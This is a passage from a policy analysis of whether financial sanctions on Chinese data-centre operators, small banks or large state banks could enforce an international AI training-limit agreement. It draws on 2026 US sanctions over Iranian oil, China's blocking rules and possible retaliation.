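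On 2 May the Commerce Ministry publicly ordered Chinese companies to disregard the American sanctions on the same five refiners, the first use of blocking rules China introduced in 2021. Fortune's *China’s unprecedented defiance of U.S. sanctions triggers showdown* (2026) describes lenders "scrambling to understand" the order, which conflicted with another government body's quiet instruction to be careful. The rules let a company apply for an exemption if it can show that obeying them would cause exceptional hardship, so Beijing could excuse a large bank without withdrawing the order.

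The amounts were large enough to matter for a data-centre programme too. Hengli's listed parent expected to arrange 235 billion yuan of bank credit for itself and all its units in 2026, more than half the yearly cost of the draft national data-centre plan. But some of that was revolving credit, which a company borrows and repays repeatedly, and the pause affected only new loans to the sanctioned refiners.

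This is the best evidence that dollar sanctions can reach domestic yuan finance. But the pause was temporary and came as verbal advice, and it is unclear how long it lasted. Hengli is also much less important to Beijing than Huawei or the national computing network, so a regulator might be less willing to let a strategic data centre wait for its money.

The sanctions changed Hengli's business but did not close it. Baird Maritime's *China oil refiner and shipbuilder Hengli Group thrust into geopolitical conflict* reports that the company redirected its petrochemical sales to Chinese customers. Traders expected it to depend more on oil from sanctioned countries. According to S&P Global, other refiners set up new companies with separate bank accounts in case they were sanctioned next. A data-centre operator could also set up such a company at little cost.

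### The Iran campaign since August 2026

On 24 August Bessent announced Operation Economic Outcast, which the U.S. Treasury called a "sustained and systematic campaign" against Iran's remaining sources of money. The first round of sanctions targeted about 60 people, companies and ships. Dozens of them were in mainland China and Hong Kong, including a network accused of buying laser equipment for an Iranian defence university, according to Free Press Journal's *US Sanctions China, Hong Kong Firms In Fresh Iran Crackdown*. Experts quoted in the article doubted the sanctions would do much, because small companies with little exposure to American finance are easy to replace.

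The list contained none of the Chinese banks that Washington suspected of financing the oil trade. Bessent explained why at a press conference: "Why would I want to blow up the global financial system?" (Al-Monitor, 2026). He said foreign firms should have time to correct their behaviour first.

Later rounds hit several banks:

- On 28 August the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) proposed closing American correspondent accounts to Banque Misr UAE, the Emirati arm of an Egyptian state bank. It had handled about $1.8 billion for 103 companies that the Treasury linked to possible Iranian networks, according to Xinhua's *U.S. imposes new economic sanctions on Iran* (2026).
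- In September OFAC acted against the Russian bank VTB (U.S. Treasury's *Operation Economic Outcast Sanctions Major Bank Helping Iran Evade Sanctions*). VTB is large, but the United States had already blocked it in 2022.
- In October OFAC named an Iraqi bank, several Iranian offshore banks and a Hong Kong front company, IANS's *US sanctions Hong Kong, Dubai-linked networks in fresh Iran squeeze* (2026) reported.
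- On 23 November it sanctioned more than two dozen Iranian exchange houses, front companies and staff (Xinhua's *U.S. imposes sanctions on shadow banking networks linked to Iran* (2026)).
- On 2 December FinCEN proposed closing correspondent accounts to the Emirati branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited.

As of early December, the campaign does not appear to have named a large Chinese bank, but the warnings have become harsher. In early October the Treasury told foreign banks that dealing with Iran could bring sanctions without notice, according to Israel National News' *US Treasury warns foreign banks* (2026). That warning leaves little of the grace period Bessent described in August.

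Part of the reason for sparing the large banks was diplomatic. Xi Jinping was due in Washington in late September, and *The U.S. declared an ‘onslaught’ on Iran. China’s banks got a pass* (Tang and Amiri, 2026) quotes several analysts who thought neither side would risk the visit. *Bessent to hold talks with China on Iran financial ties* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Bessent planned to raise the matter with Vice Premier He Lifeng beforehand. But Xi's visit was over by October, and he and Trump had met again in Shenzhen by late November. Washington still had not acted against the large banks afterwards, so the timing of the summits cannot be the whole explanation.

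FinCEN's December proposal applies only to United Bank Limited's UAE branches and expressly excludes the Pakistani parent and all its branches in other countries, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Cutting UAE Branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited* (2026). Washington could use the same method on a Chinese bank by closing American accounts only to its Dubai or Singapore branches. That would be much less dangerous than cutting off the whole bank and would make later threats more believable, but it would not directly affect the bank's yuan lending at home.

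### What the Taiwan scenarios assume

The fullest public study of a cut-off is a 2023 report by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group. It assumes that the G7 countries act together in a major confrontation over Taiwan that stops short of war. The sanctions it considers range from measures against individuals and selected industries to measures against the largest institutions in China's banking system. The most severe case puts at least $3 trillion of trade and financial flows at immediate risk of disruption, excluding China's foreign reserves. That is almost as much as Britain's annual output in 2022.

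The $3 trillion is the amount of business the sanctions would disrupt. The final loss could be much smaller, because a payment that fails might go through another bank a month later. According to the study, sanctions on this scale would still be politically difficult unless China had invaded Taiwan or a war had begun.

Cutting off one bank over an AI agreement would be a smaller step. If four large banks each handled a quarter of those flows, sanctions on one would put about $750 billion at risk, and its customers could move to the other three. But other banks would have to check those customers before opening accounts, and foreign companies might avoid the remaining Chinese banks for fear that Washington would sanction them next.

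A breach of an AI agreement would also be harder for the public to see than an invasion. Governments might spend weeks arguing over whether a data centre had broken the limit on training. But people who believe superintelligence could kill everyone would see a secret attempt to build it as at least as serious as a war. How much damage a president would accept depends on which of these views prevails in Washington at the time.

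### How China could retaliate

In their 2024 study of such a crisis, Wright and colleagues examine China's possible responses, including use of its 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. The law lets Beijing freeze the assets of foreign people and organisations, refuse them visas and forbid Chinese companies to deal with them. It also bans anyone in China from helping to carry out foreign sanctions that Beijing considers discriminatory, and lets the victims sue.

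If a Japanese bank with a subsidiary in Shanghai closed ICBC's account in Tokyo for fear of American sanctions, ICBC could sue it in a Chinese court and seek compensation from the subsidiary's assets. If the Japanese bank kept the account open, it could lose its own accounts in New York. Most international banks would probably still choose to keep their New York accounts, but they would press their governments to make sure they never had to choose.

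China has already retaliated over sanctions on tiny banks. In July 2025 the European Union listed two rural Chinese lenders near the Russian border for helping Russia. The next month China banned its own organisations from dealing with two Lithuanian banks. Neither side lost much, but China showed that it would answer bank sanctions with its own. Fortune reported that analysts at Eurasia Group, a consultancy, expected "more forceful countermeasures" if Washington extended its Iran sanctions to the refiners' banks or to major state companies.

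China could retaliate more forcefully by restricting mineral exports. It refines around 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which go into the magnets in car motors, missiles and hard drives. After President Trump raised tariffs in April 2025, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of these metals. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it had run out of magnets. Arise News describes American reliance on Chinese critical minerals as a reason for both governments to keep the Iran dispute from getting worse.

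Retaliation would hurt China too. Export bans encourage other countries to open mines and refineries, and seizing foreign companies' assets would frighten investors. But if a large state bank had already lost access to dollars, Beijing would have less goodwill to protect and would be under pressure at home to respond.

### Three levels of pressure on a data centre

Suppose China had joined an agreement like the one drafted by Scher and colleagues, and inspectors found that a state-owned company in Inner Mongolia had exceeded the limit on training. The company's data centre cost 10 billion yuan. Its owners paid 2 billion, a small city bank lent 1 billion, and a large state bank agreed to lend 7 billion, of which the company has drawn 5 billion. The United States could sanction the company, the city bank or the state bank.

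| Target | What stops | How soon | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator | American goods, software and dollar payments; perhaps new loans from large banks | At once for American suppliers; about a week for loans, if regulators react as they did over Hengli | Small, unless the operator is a national phone company |
| The small bank | The bank's dollar business; lending by other small banks that need dollars | Days to a few months | Small |
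| The large state bank | Dollar payments and trade finance for thousands of unrelated companies | Days, unless Washington allows time to wind down | Very large, with retaliation likely |

If Washington sanctioned the data-centre operator, the company would lose its American suppliers, and other foreign suppliers would become nervous. It would keep the building, the chips and the 5 billion yuan it had already drawn. If regulators treated the remaining 2 billion as new credit, construction of the next hall might stop while Beijing decided what to do. A policy bank or the company's owners could then supply the money.

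Freezing the assets of a company that only runs data centres would cause Washington few problems. But under the draft national plan, China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the network. Freezing their assets would disrupt roaming, international calls and shared undersea cables, and American phone companies would need licences to keep connecting with them. OFAC could instead name a single data-centre subsidiary, since the 50 Percent Rule would not extend that freeze to the parent.

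How quickly a cutoff takes effect depends on the procedure. American banks had ten days to close any accounts they held for Bank of Kunlun. FinCEN's procedure starts with a proposed ban, which is open for comment for 30 days after publication and is not binding until it becomes final, but customers may leave before then. In 2005 the US Treasury proposed such a ban on Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau that it accused of helping North Korea. Depositors withdrew about a third of their money within days, and the local authorities took over the bank.

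A city bank on the Chinese mainland would be easier to save, since the central bank could replace any yuan that depositors withdrew. Its exporting customers would move their dollar business elsewhere. The 1 billion yuan loan would remain outstanding, and after a year or so the bank might be willing to lend the operator more, as Kunlun was with Iran. The main effect would be on other small banks. A bank in a port city, with hundreds of exporters as customers, would probably refuse to lend to AI projects on the sanctions list, while one in a farming district might see an opportunity to lend to them.

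**Sanctioning the large state bank** would do far more harm, mostly to people with no connection to AI. Chinese importers could not use the bank to pay Iowa farmers for soybeans, and American shops could not pay suppliers that banked there. It would also disrupt financial markets. Even a short outage at one modest unit of ICBC caused trouble in November 2023, when hackers disabled a New York subsidiary that settled trades in US government bonds. The subsidiary temporarily owed the American bank BNY Mellon about $9 billion, and its parent had to send it more capital.

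Washington could reduce the shock by giving everyone several months to wind down dealings with the bank, but the bank would use that time to move money out of American reach. The data centre would keep its 5 billion yuan, and the central bank could ensure the data centre received the other 2 billion.

None of the three would work fast enough to interrupt the breach. A cluster of 10,000 Ascend 950DTs could pass the agreement's limit in about 12 days, using chips the operator already owns. Financial measures could raise the cost of the next data centre and might persuade Beijing to shut down the one in breach. A coalition would need physical control over the chips, or some other way of switching them off, to stop a training run in progress.

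### Would anyone believe the threat?

The case against the threat is that the United States did not cut off the banks behind Iran's oil trade with China in 2026, even though it was at war with Iran. China was buying more than 80 percent of Iran's oil shipments, so cutting off those banks was an obvious way to reduce Iran's income. The Treasury secretary explained publicly that he had held back because he feared the consequences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) observed that any effective campaign would have to hit China and that American credibility was at stake. If Washington would not take this step to help end a war, Beijing has good reason to doubt that it would do so over an AI training run.

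Removing cheap Iranian oil from the market could also push up oil prices that were already high (Fortune, 2026), whereas blocking a data-centre loan would not affect them. So the Iran case somewhat overstates how reluctant Washington would be to block such a loan, although losing a large bank would do the same damage whatever the reason.

Supporters of financial pressure answer that banks obey threats even when governments never carry them out. Large Chinese state banks have complied with American sanctions on Iran, North Korea and even senior officials in Hong Kong, according to The Edge Singapore. Carrie Lam, then the city's leader, said in 2020 that she kept piles of cash at home because she had no bank account. China's government fully supported her, but its state banks would not risk serving her.

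This caution makes sense even if a bank thinks the threat very unlikely, because a loan earns little compared with what the bank could lose. At Bank of China's net interest margin of 1.27 percent, a loan of 10 billion yuan earns about 127 million yuan a year before staff costs and loan losses. The bank's profit in 2025 was 257.9 billion yuan. If losing its dollar accounts would cost it one year's profit, a chance of about one in 2,000 of that happening would outweigh the income from the loan.

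If the bank financed a larger share of the programme by lending 400 billion yuan, the draft plan's average annual cost, it would earn about 5 billion and could accept a risk of nearly 2 percent. The state, which owns the bank, might accept a much higher risk because it wants the data centres for reasons other than interest income.

Chinese banks' past compliance is weak evidence that they would stop financing AI, because Beijing could tolerate the earlier cases. Russian traders found other routes, and Hengli could wait for a loan. Edgard Kagan, a former American diplomat quoted by Tang and Amiri, described China's habit of avoiding explicit American red lines while ignoring the purpose behind them. Quietly pausing loans to a refinery is an easy way to do that, but pausing loans to a national AI programme would mean giving up what Beijing wanted.

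The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours tough sanctions, argues in *Operation Economic Outcast's Success Depends on Aggressive, Sustained Enforcement* (2026) that rigorous enforcement could meaningfully curb Iran's evasion. More enforcement would make threats to banks more believable. But every round that avoids the large Chinese banks also shows them how far Washington is prepared to go, and by December 2026 they had seen at least six rounds.

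The threat would probably make large banks reluctant to deal with a particular sanctioned company, but it probably would not stop a programme that Beijing has decided to protect. It would be most useful early on, while the leadership was still undecided and a bank chairman's worries might influence the decision.

### Would allies make a difference?

The United States acted alone in August 2026 and pressed other countries to follow. The Philadelphia Inquirer described the response as a "collective global shrug". If the United States again acted alone after a breach of an AI agreement, a Chinese bank could keep its euro and yen accounts, at least with European and Japanese banks willing to risk serving it.

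An AI agreement should do better, because the other members would have promised in advance to act against a violator. If the European Union, Britain and Japan took part, a large Chinese bank would lose nearly all its important foreign-currency business. Beijing would also find it harder to punish one country and spare the rest. But the cost would be far higher than in a purely American campaign, and Germany and Japan sell much more to China relative to the size of their economies than the United States does. They might sign an agreement with this penalty and then argue about whether the breach was serious enough to use it.

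Allies would probably help more with sanctions on the operator than with sanctions on a large bank. Once an operator has its yuan loan, it mainly needs foreign parts and services, many of which come from Europe, Japan and South Korea. If those governments also froze the operator's assets, a Japanese supplier would no longer have to guess whether Washington would punish it for a sale, because the sale would be illegal under Japanese law. The allies would lose a few customers, whereas sanctions on a large bank could disrupt all their trade with China.

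### A bank built to be sanctioned

Beijing could also prepare for sanctions by creating another state bank like Kunlun. The new bank would have no foreign business and would lend only to AI data centres. If it had to hold capital equal to 10 percent of its loans, it would need 200 billion yuan of capital to finance the entire 2 trillion yuan draft plan. The Finance Ministry could raise that by selling bonds at home. The central bank could lend the rest, so the large commercial banks would not have to lend to the new bank.

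Such a bank would suit data centres better than Kunlun suited the oil trade. Kunlun needed Iranians who would accept yuan and spend it on Chinese goods, whereas a data-centre bank would deal with Chinese builders and equipment makers, who want yuan anyway. It would hold no dollars for OFAC to block by putting it on the SDN List.

The protection would be incomplete. When the new bank paid a construction company, the money would usually arrive in an account at ICBC or one of the other large banks. Washington could treat handling the payment as helping a blocked bank and threaten ICBC after all. It could also penalise the new bank's owner, which might be the Finance Ministry itself. Small Wars Journal recommends a similar approach for Iranian oil, arguing that China's blocking order largely insulates the small refiners but leaves their parent groups and financial counterparties exposed.

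Either step would again require the United States to decide whether to attack institutions at the centre of the Chinese economy, a decision it has avoided so far. Kunlun protected the large banks because Washington chose to punish only Kunlun. A data-centre bank would work for as long as Washington made the same choice, and Beijing could set one up far faster than it could build a fab.
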